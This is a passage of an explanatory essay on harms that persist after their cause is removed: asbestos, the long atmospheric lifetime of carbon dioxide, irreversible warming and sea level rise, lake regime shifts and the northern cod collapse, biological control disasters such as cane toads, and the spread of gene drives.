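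*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case studies published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, shows how early the warnings about asbestos came. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers and described its particles as sharp and glass-like. In 1906 a French report described about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study in 1930 found lung scarring in two-thirds of the longest-serving workers at one factory. Britain introduced dust controls the following year, but they covered only part of the industry and inspectors rarely enforced them.

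Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in the 1930s and 1940s and to mesothelioma by 1960, including in people who had only lived near mines. Most European countries waited until the 1980s or 1990s to ban it. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (nearly €19 billion) in building and compensation costs.

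A collection of warnings that proved correct cannot show how often warnings are wrong. In the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this objection by examining 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They concluded that regulators had acted on a mistaken warning in only four. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question. This weakens the objection, though cases listed by critics are not a random sample of warnings.

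Removing asbestos is slow and expensive but requires no new science. Workers seal off the room, wet the material to keep down dust, and take it away in sealed bags. Most of it goes to landfill, although furnaces can melt it into harmless glass. In 2022 a committee of the British Parliament recommended removing all asbestos from public and commercial buildings within 40 years. The government declined to set a deadline, partly because careless removal can expose more people than leaving the material alone. Poland has set a deadline of 2032 but is far behind schedule. Asbestos in buildings is therefore permanent only if people don't pay to remove it, but no treatment can remove the fibres from someone's lungs.

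### How long carbon dioxide stays in the air

Several processes remove carbon dioxide from the air, at very different speeds. Plants and the surface of the sea take up a large part within decades, and currents carry more into the deep ocean over centuries. The sea cannot absorb it all, because dissolved carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic and less able to absorb more. Over thousands of years, shells and chalky sediments on the sea floor dissolve and neutralise some of the acid, which lets the ocean take up more. Reactions with rocks on land remove the rest over hundreds of thousands of years.

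Joos and colleagues (2013) compared models of what happens to a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, about ten years' worth of present emissions from fossil fuels. Their average result fits the formula

$$f(t) = 0.217 + 0.224\,e^{-t/394} + 0.282\,e^{-t/36.5} + 0.276\,e^{-t/4.3},$$

where $f$ is the share still in the air after $t$ years. The last three terms shrink at very different rates, and the first does not shrink at all, so the formula is useful only for the first thousand years or so.

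| Time since release | Share still in the air |
|---|---|
| 100 years | About 41% |
| 1,000 years | About 25% (16–34%) |
| 10,000 years | 10–25% |

The range for 10,000 years comes from the IPCC's 2013 report, which drew on a comparison of nine models by Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009), in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*. In the models, larger releases also lasted longer. Once the ocean had absorbed its share, about 20% of a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air, compared with about 35% of 5,000 billion tonnes, roughly what burning all the available fossil fuel would produce. A chemical with a fixed half-life, by contrast, loses the same fraction in a given time however much is released.

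Archer and colleagues blame poor communication for the common belief that carbon dioxide lasts only about a century. A 1990 IPCC summary for policymakers gave it a lifetime of 50 to 200 years, which described how quickly the ocean takes up its share but left out the gas that remains in the air afterwards. Deep-sea sediments support a longer lifetime. They show that a large release of carbon warmed the planet about 55 million years ago, and that recovery took around 150,000 years.

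### Why warming would stop but not reverse

Climate scientists have concluded that the planet's temperature will stay roughly level once carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much as they emit. The planet will warm little further, but the warming that has already occurred will last for at least a thousand years.

Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, modelled what would happen if carbon dioxide rose to various peaks and emissions then stopped at once. In every run, the temperature stayed within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped until the year 3000. About 40% of the peak increase in carbon dioxide was still in the atmosphere then. Land and sea had already absorbed about half of the emissions by the time of the peak, so this 40% equals about 20% of all emissions, the share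 that typically remains after a millennium.

The temperature stays level because two changes nearly cancel out. As carbon dioxide declines, it traps less heat, which should cool the planet. While emissions continue, the deep ocean keeps the surface cooler by absorbing heat, but as the deep water warms, it absorbs less, which should warm the surface. Both changes depend on how fast the deep ocean mixes with the water above, so they proceed at a similar pace.

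A worked example shows how close the balance is. If each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3°C, a concentration of $C$ parts per million eventually produces a warming of

$$3 \times \log_2(C/280),$$

where 280 is the level before industry. At a peak of 800 parts per million, the eventual warming would be 4.5°C. Solomon and colleagues found that only 50–60% of the eventual warming has arrived by the peak, or about 2.3–2.7°C. If emissions then stop, the concentration falls to about 490 by the year 3000. The eventual warming at 490 is 2.4°C, and by then nearly all of it has arrived. The planet is about as warm as it was on the day emissions stopped.

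If people instead held carbon dioxide at 800 parts per million, the temperature would continue to rise towards 4.5°C. They would have to keep emitting to maintain that concentration, because the land and sea would still be absorbing the gas. Older discussions of "committed" warming often assumed a constant concentration, which is one reason many people believe that much more warming is already unavoidable.

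Later modelling supports the finding that temperature stays roughly level after emissions stop. In 2020 Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models and found an average cooling of 0.07°C 50 years after emissions stopped. Individual models ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of further warming. Matthews, Solomon and Pierrehumbert (2012) conclude in *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* that warming depends on the total amount of carbon people have emitted. Each additional tonne therefore adds a little lasting warming.

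Some damage would keep growing even if the temperature stabilized. According to *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss*, past emissions alone would eventually make the ocean lose about four times as much oxygen as it has lost so far. Solomon and colleagues also expected that if carbon dioxide peaked at 600 parts per million, dry seasons in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia would have 13–16% less rain for centuries. By comparison, rainfall fell by about 10% over one or two decades in the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

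In 2009, Solomon and colleagues defined "irreversible" as lasting beyond the year 3000, and they did not consider removing carbon dioxide from the air. Their result therefore shows what will happen if people stop emitting but do nothing about the carbon dioxide already there. Buhr and colleagues found that climate researchers usually specify a time scale for irreversibility, while ecologists are often vague about it.

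### What removing carbon could reverse

Many plans for meeting climate targets now include an overshoot, in which the temperature passes a limit such as 1.5°C and people later bring it down by removing carbon dioxide. *Continued permafrost ecosystem carbon loss under net-zero and negative emissions* (2025) reports that changes in global temperature, rainfall and sea ice are largely reversible in models, though not along exactly the same path. But refreezing permafrost, ground that normally stays frozen all year, does not put back the carbon that microbes turned into greenhouse gases when it thawed. Northern permafrost soils hold about 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, considerably more than the atmosphere does.

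Sea level rise is the clearest lasting effect. Deep ocean water keeps warming and expanding for centuries, and ice sheets that melt in a few hundred years may need many thousands to grow back. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) estimates that the sea will rise about 80 cm by 2300 without an overshoot, plus about 40 cm for every century the temperature stays above 1.5°C. In unlucky cases the rise could be around three times as large. Lowering the temperature sooner would prevent some of the rise, but people living on the coast would not see the sea return to its old level. The paper also lists crop yields, deep-sea conditions and biodiversity on land among the things that may not recover promptly.

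The cost of lowering the temperature is easier to estimate. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as emitting it warms it, cooling by a tenth of a degree means removing about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of current emissions. Part of that would come from the sea, which releases carbon dioxide as the amount in the air falls. At $100 a tonne, the removal would cost $22 trillion, or $440 billion a year for 50 years. At $600 a tonne, which is closer to the current cost of removal by machine, it would cost $132 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

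Actual removal is much smaller. According to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), methods other than planting trees and managing soils removed about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the early 2020s, which is less than the world emits in twenty minutes.

### Permanent by physics or by price

Most of these harms include parts that people could reverse if they paid enough and parts that no payment could reverse within a lifetime.

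| What remains | What reversal would take | Kind of permanence |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs in old equipment | Collecting the fluid and burning it in special furnaces | None, if countries finish the job |
| PFAS in rain and the open sea | Filtering vast amounts of water while more PFAS arrive | By price, with no plausible budget |
| Asbestos in buildings | Decades of careful demolition and repair | By price |
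| Asbestos in lungs | No known method | Physical |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Machines, trees or crushed rock on a huge scale | By price |
| Higher seas | Thousands of years of snowfall on the ice sheets | Physical, on the scale of a lifetime |

Better technology could move some harms out of the "by price" category. In 2022 Brittany Trang, William Dichtel and colleagues used inexpensive chemicals to destroy one large group of PFAS at around 100°C, while incinerators need about 1,000°C. The Royal Society of Chemistry is supporting eight young companies working to capture, destroy or replace PFAS. If such methods become cheap, treating polluted sites and factory waste could become routine.

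People have to collect PFAS before they can destroy them. General Electric spent about $1.7 billion dredging roughly 140 tonnes of PCBs from the Hudson River in New York between 2009 and 2015. That is about $12,000 per kilogram, a small fraction of the cost of removing PFAS, because the PCBs were concentrated in patches of mud. *The PFAS roadmap* (2026) concludes that badly contaminated groundwater will probably never be clean again "irrespective of advances in treatment", and that people will have to treat the water as they use it.

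By this measure carbon dioxide is the more promising target. Its concentration in air is about ten billion times that of PFOA in Tibetan rain, though far lower than in a power station's chimney. Engineers also don't need to find particular sites, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere and a machine in Iceland can remove what a car in India emitted. The main obstacles are energy, money and carbon storage, and all of these could become cheaper to overcome.

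Counting on this is risky because a government that expects cheap removal later may allow more emissions now. If the technology falls short, the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the air. Even if it succeeds, the sea will have risen further in the meantime. Clean-up can also create new pollution. *Emerging PFAS*, for example, lists incineration among the sources of the smallest PFAS, which are the hardest to filter out.

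## Ecosystems that did not return when the pressure was lifted

The planet would stay warm after emissions stopped because carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly. An ecosystem, by contrast, can stay damaged after pollution or fishing falls to its old level because it has settled into a new state that maintains itself. Ecologists call this a regime shift. Their standard example is a shallow lake, and many of them have suspected that the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland was one too.

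### How a lake stays murky

Most shallow lakes were probably once clear, with plants growing on the bottom. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes what happens when farms and sewage add nutrients. The water hardly changes at first, but once the nutrients pass a threshold, algae cloud the water and the plants die for lack of light. The nutrients then have to fall well below that threshold before the lake clears, an effect called hysteresis.

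Feedbacks hold each state in place. In a clear lake, plants take up nutrients, keep the mud from moving and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. This keeps the water clear, so the plants get light. In a murky lake, the water fleas have no plants to hide in, so fish eat most of them and the algae multiply. Waves and bottom-feeding fish also stir up the bare mud, which blocks the light new plants need.

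Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal model of such a system:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}.$$

Here $x$ is murkiness, $a$ is the inflow of nutrients and $b$ is the rate at which the lake loses them. The last term represents nutrients the lake recycles internally, which increase steeply once murkiness passes $h$. The table shows where the lake settles when $b$, $r$ and $h$ are all 1 and $p$ is 8.

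| Inflow of nutrients | Final murkiness if the lake starts clear | Final murkiness if it starts murky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

With these numbers, a clear lake turns murky when the inflow rises above about 0.66, but a murky lake clears only when the inflow drops below about 0.39. Between those values, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

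A sudden disturbance can also move the lake from one state to the other. At an inflow of 0.5, a clear lake tips if something temporarily doubles its murkiness from 0.5 to 1. At an inflow of 0.6, the lake looks almost as clear, but an increase of about 45% is enough to tip it.

Fishing made Caribbean coral reefs fragile. It removed many of the fish that eat algae, and sea urchins took over the grazing. After a hurricane wrecked reefs in 1981, the urchins kept the algae down and coral began to grow back. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae smothered the reefs. The reefs might have survived the disease if the fish had still been there.

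### Restoring a lake

Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater meadows in the late 1960s, when phosphorus exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre. The meadows returned only after phosphorus had fallen below 0.10.

In 1979 the authorities cut the flow of phosphorus into the lake by about two-thirds and began flushing it with cleaner water. Algae soon fell by roughly three-quarters, but the lake stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. Plants later recolonised the shallowest parts and then stopped spreading. Starting in 1993, commercial fishing reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Zebra mussels, which filter the water, came back, and by 1996 the whole lake was clear. Dredging and heavy rain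 clouded it in 2002, but it cleared again the following year.

Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot prove which change cleared the lake. Experiments on other lakes provide better evidence that fish matter. Scheffer and colleagues describe temporarily removing most of a lake's fish as "shock therapy", which can clear the water permanently if nutrient levels are not too high. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) say in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* that lakes usually turn murky again within five to ten years of fish removal unless nutrients are also reduced.

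Davidson and colleagues studied 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States, and doubt that such lakes have two stable states. If each lake tended towards one of two states, averaging measurements over several years should have separated the lakes into two groups. Instead, the lakes fell more neatly along a single line. In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages. The researchers think lakes respond to nutrients gradually and with a delay, partly because long-lived fish, buried seeds and altered mud are slow to change. Other long-term studies have found delays of 10 to 15 years in fish and underwater plants.

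This is strong evidence about algae, but murky water has other causes. In Lake Veluwe the algae declined promptly as phosphorus fell, as Davidson and colleagues would expect, but stirred-up mud kept the water murky. A study that measured only algae would have missed most of the hysteresis in that lake.

### The collapse of northern cod

People had fished for northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland for centuries, mostly from small boats near the shore. Catches surged in the 1960s after the arrival of European factory trawlers, which could drag huge nets far offshore and freeze the fish on board, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical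 miles in 1977. The cod partly recovered, but Canadian trawlers then fished them heavily. The stock fell by an estimated 99% in the thirty years to 1992, according to *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*.

The Canadian government closed the fishery that July, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government meant the moratorium to last two years (Pedersen, Thompson and colleagues, 2017, *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*). The stock kept shrinking until 1995. In 2003 COSEWIC, the committee that assesses Canada's endangered species, found "virtually no recovery" in offshore waters.

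The cod increased mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then hardly at all until 2024, when the government reopened the commercial fishery. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports that the spawning stock has since grown from 338,000 to 542,000 tonnes, and that the government raised the catch limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes in June 2026.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada now thinks it 70% likely that the cod stock is in its "healthy zone", which starts at 80% of the stock size that would support the largest sustainable catch. The department has repeatedly lowered its estimate of that size. The cod have undoubtedly increased, but by less than their official status suggests, as the department itself warns. By the 2026 standard, they were already 20% above the danger limit in 2022, when the government still classed them as critical. *Improved Northern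 Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), a statement from the conservation group Oceana Canada, objects to the word "healthy" for this reason.

### Why the cod took so long

Continued fishing is the simplest explanation. Small inshore fisheries operated in most years of the moratorium, and deaths from fishing fell again when the government closed one of them in 2003. The department estimates, however, that fishing has killed less than 5% of adult cod a year since 2004, while other causes have killed more than a third in an average year. According to The Narwhal, the fisheries scientists George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that the department had underestimated the role of overfishing. If Rose and Walters are right, the cod needed a more complete ban, and their failure to recover doesn't imply that they had crossed a threshold.

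The department puts more weight on food. Cod eat capelin, a small fish whose numbers collapsed in 1991 after a run of extremely cold years. Capelin depend on the plankton that bloom when the sea ice retreats, so a change in the ice can affect cod a few years later. The shortage of capelin accounts for most of the cod's estimated natural deaths since 2010. Capelin have never returned to their old numbers, but in 2024 and 2025, when the cod began to increase again, they were close to their highest level since the collapse. This explanation does not require a threshold either, since the cod could recover whenever their food did.

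Harp seals are probably a minor reason that the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador have not fully recovered, although many people in Newfoundland blame them. In a food-web model that The Wildlife Society describes, 50% more capelin would let the cod recover fully even if the number of seals stayed the same.

Predators could create a true threshold, however. Suppose that seals eat 10,000 tonnes of cod a year. A stock of 100,000 tonnes loses 10% and may easily replace it, but a stock of 20,000 tonnes loses half. If the seals have other food and do not decline along with the cod, a small stock can stay small even with no fishing. Researchers have found evidence of this in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. Small fish that adult cod once kept scarce can have a similar effect if they multiply and eat the young cod.

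Cod may also breed less successfully when there are few of them. Usually each parent in a depleted population leaves more surviving young, because there is less competition. When each leaves fewer instead, biologists call it an Allee effect. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) found strong evidence of one in a separate stock off Newfoundland's south coast. It set in when the spawning stock fell below roughly 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes, although different assumptions lowered the figure to between 62,000 and 65,000. Below that level recovery slows, but the stock does not necessarily shrink, so an Allee effect need not make a collapse permanent.

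The northern cod's growth since 2024 fits the food explanation best, but it does not rule out hysteresis. Fishing has stayed far lighter than before the collapse, so nobody has tested whether the stock could have grown under the heavier fishing it once withstood.

### How common thresholds are

Other fish have recovered from equally severe collapses. The stock of Norwegian spring-spawning herring fell from more than 14 million tonnes in 1956 to less than 0.1 million in 1972, but it is now one of the largest herring stocks in the world, according to *Stock collapse and its effect on species interactions*.

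In 2009, Holly Jones and Oswald Schmitz reviewed 240 studies of ecosystems damaged by logging, farming, oil spills, trawling and other causes. Everything they measured recovered in 83 of the studies, nothing did in 67, and the results were mixed in the other 90. Forests that recovered took about 42 years on average, and the sea floor usually took less than ten. In a larger review in 2018, Jones and other colleagues found that ecosystems usually move back towards their earlier state but rarely recover completely. On average, active restoration worked no better than ending the damage.

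Hillebrand (2020) looked for thresholds in 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing, drawn from 36 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). If ecosystems often flip between two states, their responses should form two clusters, but they didn't in any of the 36 datasets. A threshold should also make responses vary more once some ecosystems have crossed it, and only three datasets convincingly showed this. Damage usually increased with pressure, with no clear sign of a threshold.

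Hillebrand also ran the tests on simulated data and found that modest random variation was enough to hide real thresholds. Steven Lade and three colleagues stressed this in a 2021 reply. If one lake tips at a low level of nutrients and another at a high level, pooling their data produces a smooth curve even though both tipped abruptly. The tests also measured how ecosystems respond to pressure, which is only indirect evidence about whether they recover when it ends.

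On policy, Hillebrand worries that people who believe in a safe limit will ignore the damage done below it, while Lade and colleagues worry that people who ignore a possible threshold will count on a recovery that never comes. Both fears are reasonable, and reducing the pressure early addresses both.

Capon (2015) found that most studies reporting multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems lacked convincing evidence, and that the good evidence came mainly from shallow temperate lakes. True thresholds therefore seem to exist in some ecosystems but are not the rule. Anyone who proposes a new threshold should have to demonstrate that it exists, and this applies to the one Park and colleagues modelled for the loss of human skill to AI.

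### Telling slow recovery from none

If an ecosystem is recovering slowly, people need only keep the pressure off, but if feedbacks hold it in a new state, it will stay there until people reduce the pressure further or force it out of that state, for example by removing fish.

A lake that is recovering slowly can be almost impossible to tell apart for years from one that will never recover. In the model, suppose two lakes both start with a murkiness of 1.64, and one unit of time is a year. People cut the inflow of nutrients to 0.38 in the first lake, just below the threshold for clearing, and to 0.39 in the second, just above it. After ten years, murkiness is about 1.21 in the first lake and 1.25 in the second, a difference that ordinary weather would hide. The first lake clears after about twenty years, while the second never does.

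Growth from very low numbers is also hard to detect. A fish stock at 1% of its former size that grows by 10% a year is still below 3% after ten years, and takes 41 years to reach half its old size. A survey that misses a few large shoals could easily make such a stock look as if it weren't growing.

Perälä and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Newfoundland's cod had not recovered after thirty years of greatly reduced fishing, but the northern stock nearly doubled over the next four years. Pedersen and colleagues had already found signs of change in a study of 30 species of fish that live near the sea floor. The mix of species began to return to its old pattern before the total weight of fish increased much.

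Scheffer and colleagues do not consider a large, sudden change sufficient proof that an ecosystem has two stable states. They find the case most convincing when the ecosystem has shifted repeatedly, researchers have identified the feedbacks that maintain each state, and a model shows that those feedbacks are strong enough. An experiment is better still, but manipulating a food web is much easier in a small lake, where people can remove the fish, than in the north-west Atlantic.

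It is still uncertain whether the south-coast cod will recover. In November 2026 government scientists said the stock was near its lowest recorded level and showed no sign of recovery (Fagan, 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*). The stock may be below the level at which an Allee effect sets in, or warmer water may now suit other species better. Canada closed the fishery for only three years in the 1990s and then let catches return to their 1980s level, so nobody knows how the stock would have responded to a closure as long as that of the northern cod fishery.

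## Organisms released on purpose: biological control and gene drives

Northern cod took decades to grow back from very low numbers, but some animals multiply much faster in a new country. In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist working for Queensland's sugar industry, brought 101 cane toads from Hawaii to north-east Australia to eat the beetles whose larvae were destroying sugar cane. Biologists call this biological control, the use of one species to reduce another. The toads' descendants now occupy more than a million square kilometres.

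### Cane toads in Australia

The toads bred quickly in a pond at Gordonvale, near Cairns, and in August researchers released about 2,400 young toads. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that they could become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government halted releases but relented the following year, and by March 1937 researchers had released about 62,000.

Nobody had checked whether toads would eat enough beetles to reduce their numbers. The adult beetles spend much of their time in trees and the larvae live underground, so the toads rarely encountered either. Growers eventually controlled the beetles with insecticide.

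A female toad can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time. The toads' advance sped up from about 10 km a year at first to about 50 km a year by the 2000s, partly because the fastest toads reach the front together and breed with one another. They crossed into Western Australia in 2009.

Cane toads are poisonous, and Australian predators had no experience of them. Large goannas (monitor lizards) declined by more than 90% in some places after the toads arrived, and northern quolls, which are small marsupial predators, disappeared from others. But the toads are not known to have driven any species to extinction. Some predators have adapted. Black snakes from areas with long-established toads tolerate the poison better and tend to avoid eating toads.

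People have found a way to speed up that adjustment. In 2024 Georgia Ward-Fear and colleagues reported releasing young toads, too small to kill a goanna, ahead of the invasion in north-west Australia. Goannas that ate them fell ill and learned to avoid toads. Goannas survived the invasion at the release sites but almost vanished from comparison sites. Like the software repairs that made computer worms harmless, this reduced the damage without removing the cause, and nobody has a practical way to remove the toads from the mainland.

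### The rosy wolfsnail

The rosy wolfsnail, a predator from the south-eastern United States, did worse damage because the native snails it ate lived only on small islands. Officials released it in Hawaii in 1955 to eat the giant African snail, a crop pest, and in French Polynesia on Tahiti in 1974 and Moorea in 1977. By then, biologists had already warned that it was eating native snails in Hawaii.

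The wolfsnail tracks other snails by their slime trails, even up trees, and readily eats small ones. Moorea had seven species of *Partula*, a group of tree snails that biologists had studied for decades to understand how new species form. Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson watched the wolfsnail advance across the island at about 1.2 km a year. By 1987 all seven species had disappeared from the wild, though some survived in captivity. The Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, once had 61 species of *Partula* and its close relatives. Trevor Coote and Éric Loève found only five still living there in 2003.

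Giant African snails remain common on many Pacific islands. They have declined in some places, including some without wolfsnails, so there is little evidence that releasing wolfsnails achieved anything.

### How often biological control works

Most releases have neither solved the problem nor caused a disaster, and many of the released insects died out. Matthew Cock and colleagues counted the introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010, and Mark Schwarzländer and colleagues did the same for organisms released against weeds.

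| | Against insect pests | Against weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 6,158 | 1,555 |
| Releases that led to a lasting population | 33% | 63% |
| Target species controlled at least somewhere | 29% of 588 | 66% of 175 |

The second study counted partial control, so the figures in the last row are not strictly comparable. Only 10% of individual releases against insect pests brought satisfactory control.

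Some releases brought very large benefits. In 1888 and 1889 an entomologist sent 129 ladybirds from Australia to California, where they and their descendants saved the citrus industry from a sap-sucking insect within about two years. In the 1980s scientists released a South American wasp in Africa to control the cassava mealybug, which was ruining a staple food of some 200 million people. The wasp spread across most of the cassava-growing region, and farmers paid nothing for it. Successful releases are very cheap because the organisms sustain their own populations, which is also why harmful releases are so hard to undo.

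Serious harm seems to be rare. Max Suckling and René Sforza concluded in 2014 that fewer than 1% of 512 organisms released to control weeds had seriously damaged other plants. Less is known about insects released to control other insects, because few people looked for harm. Bradford Hawkins and Paul Marino found in 1997 that 16% of 313 parasitic insects introduced to North America had attacked native species, but in most cases nobody knew whether the native populations had declined.

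A low rate of harm can still add up. If each release had a 1% chance of doing serious permanent damage, a hundred releases would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

Screening has reduced the risk. Governments now rarely approve predators with broad diets, and would be very unlikely to approve a toad. Since the 1970s researchers have usually tested a plant-eating insect on the weed's closest relatives and then on more distant ones. Robert Pemberton showed in 2000 that such tests are a good guide. Of the 117 organisms he examined, all established against weeds in the United States and the Caribbean, 15 fed on native plants, and only one of those 15 fed on plants that were not closely related to its target.

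Tests prevent harm only if officials act on the results. Before North American officials released a European weevil to control musk thistle in the late 1960s, researchers knew that it could feed on native thistles. Officials released it anyway because few people valued native thistles then. The weevil later severely reduced the seed production of some native thistles.

### A moth that was both a success and a threat

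The South American moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, shows how much the outcome of a release depends on the place. Settlers had brought prickly pear to Australia, and by 1925 it covered about 24 million hectares, an area the size of the United Kingdom. Farmers abandoned land they could no longer cross. Alan Dodd's team brought about 3,000 moth eggs from Argentina in 1925, bred the insects and distributed more than two billion eggs. By the early 1930s the caterpillars had destroyed most of the cactus. Australia has no native cacti, so the caterpillars had little else to eat.

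In 1957 officials released the moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, where the troublesome cacti were native. It controlled them there too, but it spread from island to island, helped by people who moved infested plants. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacked rare native cacti, and by 2017 it had reached Texas. Mexico has dozens of native prickly pear species, and farmers there grow prickly pears for food.

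A safety test in Australia could not have ruled out this harm, because the moth was safe there. The officials who chose Nevis considered the island's pastures but apparently not the mainland cacti the moth might spread to.

### When people can remove a species

Mexico has kept the moth out so far by acting early. Inspectors found the moth on two islands near Cancún in 2006 and 2007, and workers destroyed infested cacti and released sterile moths until it was gone.

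The size of an infestation matters as much as speed. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn found that Californian officials could usually eradicate a weed that covered less than a hectare. They eradicated about a third of infestations of 1 to 100 hectares and a quarter of those of 100 to 1,000, but very rarely anything larger. Eradication is easier on islands because few animals can return. Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove rats, goats and other invasive vertebrates from islands, 88% of which had succeeded.

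### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive would alter a species that already lives in a place instead of adding a new one. An animal usually has two copies of each gene and passes one, at random, to each of its young, so an animal with one copy of a new gene passes it to half of its young. According to the Gene Drive Network's *Gene drive approaches for public health* (2026), a gene drive can raise that share to as much as 99%.

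Most current designs use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

1. An animal inherits the drive from one parent and an ordinary copy of the gene from the other.
2. In the cells that make its eggs or sperm, the drive produces a protein that cuts the ordinary copy.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the drive as a template, so it now has two copies of the drive.
4. Nearly all the animal's young inherit the drive, and the process repeats in them.

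If $P$ is the chance that the copying works, an animal with one copy of the drive passes it to a share $(1+P)/2$ of its young, instead of a half. Let $q$ be the share of all gene copies in the population that carry the drive. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

$$q' = q + Pq(1-q).$$

The table starts at 1%. The first drive works 90% of the time and does not reduce its carriers' reproduction. The second works only half the time and reduces its carriers' reproduction by 10%. Whenever its copying fails, it leaves a version of the target sequence that it can no longer cut.

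| Generation | Ordinary gene | Efficient drive | Weaker drive | Unaltered copies left with the weaker drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 97% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 3% | 94% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% | 6% | 88% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% | 10% | 79% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 16% | 65% |
| 18 | 1% | Nearly 100% | 35% | 7% |

Malaria mosquitoes can produce ten generations in about a year. The weaker drive peaks at around 35% and then declines as resistant copies replace it, but by then only 7% of the gene copies are still in their original form. A drive can therefore change a species permanently even if it fails to spread through the whole species.

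### From cages to wild populations

Researchers have engineered two main types of gene drive in mosquitoes. Suppression drives reduce the population, for example by making females sterile, while modification drives spread a trait such as resistance to the malaria parasite. An early suppression drive spread through caged mosquitoes for several generations, then declined as mosquitoes resistant to the drive took over.

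In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues avoided the problem of resistance by aiming a gene drive at part of a gene called *doublesex*, which female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Almost any mutation there is harmful, so resistant mosquitoes gained no advantage. The researchers released the drive into two cages of 600 mosquitoes, at a starting share of 12.5%. All the mosquitoes carried it within seven generations in one cage and eleven in the other, and both populations then died out. Andrew Hammond and colleagues repeated the result in 2021 in larger cages that encouraged more natural behaviour, and those populations collapsed within a year. No cage has the seasons, distances or genetic variety of an African landscape, so a drive may spread much less evenly in the wild.

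Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, used simulations to test whether resistance would at least keep an escaped drive from spreading, as some people had hoped. A drive tends to spread from low numbers if $f(1+P)$ is greater than 1, where $f$ is its carriers' reproduction relative to that of ordinary animals and $P$ is the probability that the drive copies itself successfully. A drive that succeeds half the time can therefore spread even if its carriers have nearly a third fewer young.

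In a simulated population of 500, releasing ten animals almost guaranteed that a drive like the weaker one in the table would take hold. More than half of the gene copies had to be resistant before the release to keep the drive's average peak frequency below 10%. When Noble and colleagues linked five small simulated populations, one migrant every two generations was usually enough for a moderately efficient drive to escape from the first population into another.

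Mosquitoes have large families, so the fate of any one mosquito depends more on luck. By the paper's estimate, about seven would have to escape to have the same effect as one escaped animal in the basic model. The simulations also covered only modification drives. A suppression drive might wipe out the local population before spreading to another.

These results make self-spreading drives hard to test on a small scale. A new drug goes to a few volunteers before it goes to millions of people, but a small field trial of a drive could turn into a full release. Noble and colleagues therefore think these drives are best suited to purposes like malaria prevention, where the aim is to reach every wild population of the species anyway.

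Self-propagating gene drives suit local pest control poorly. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, stoats and possums by 2050. The possums were introduced from Australia, where they are protected. If New Zealand used a gene drive against them, a few animals carried to Australia, by accident or on purpose, could spread it there.

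### Designs that limit the spread

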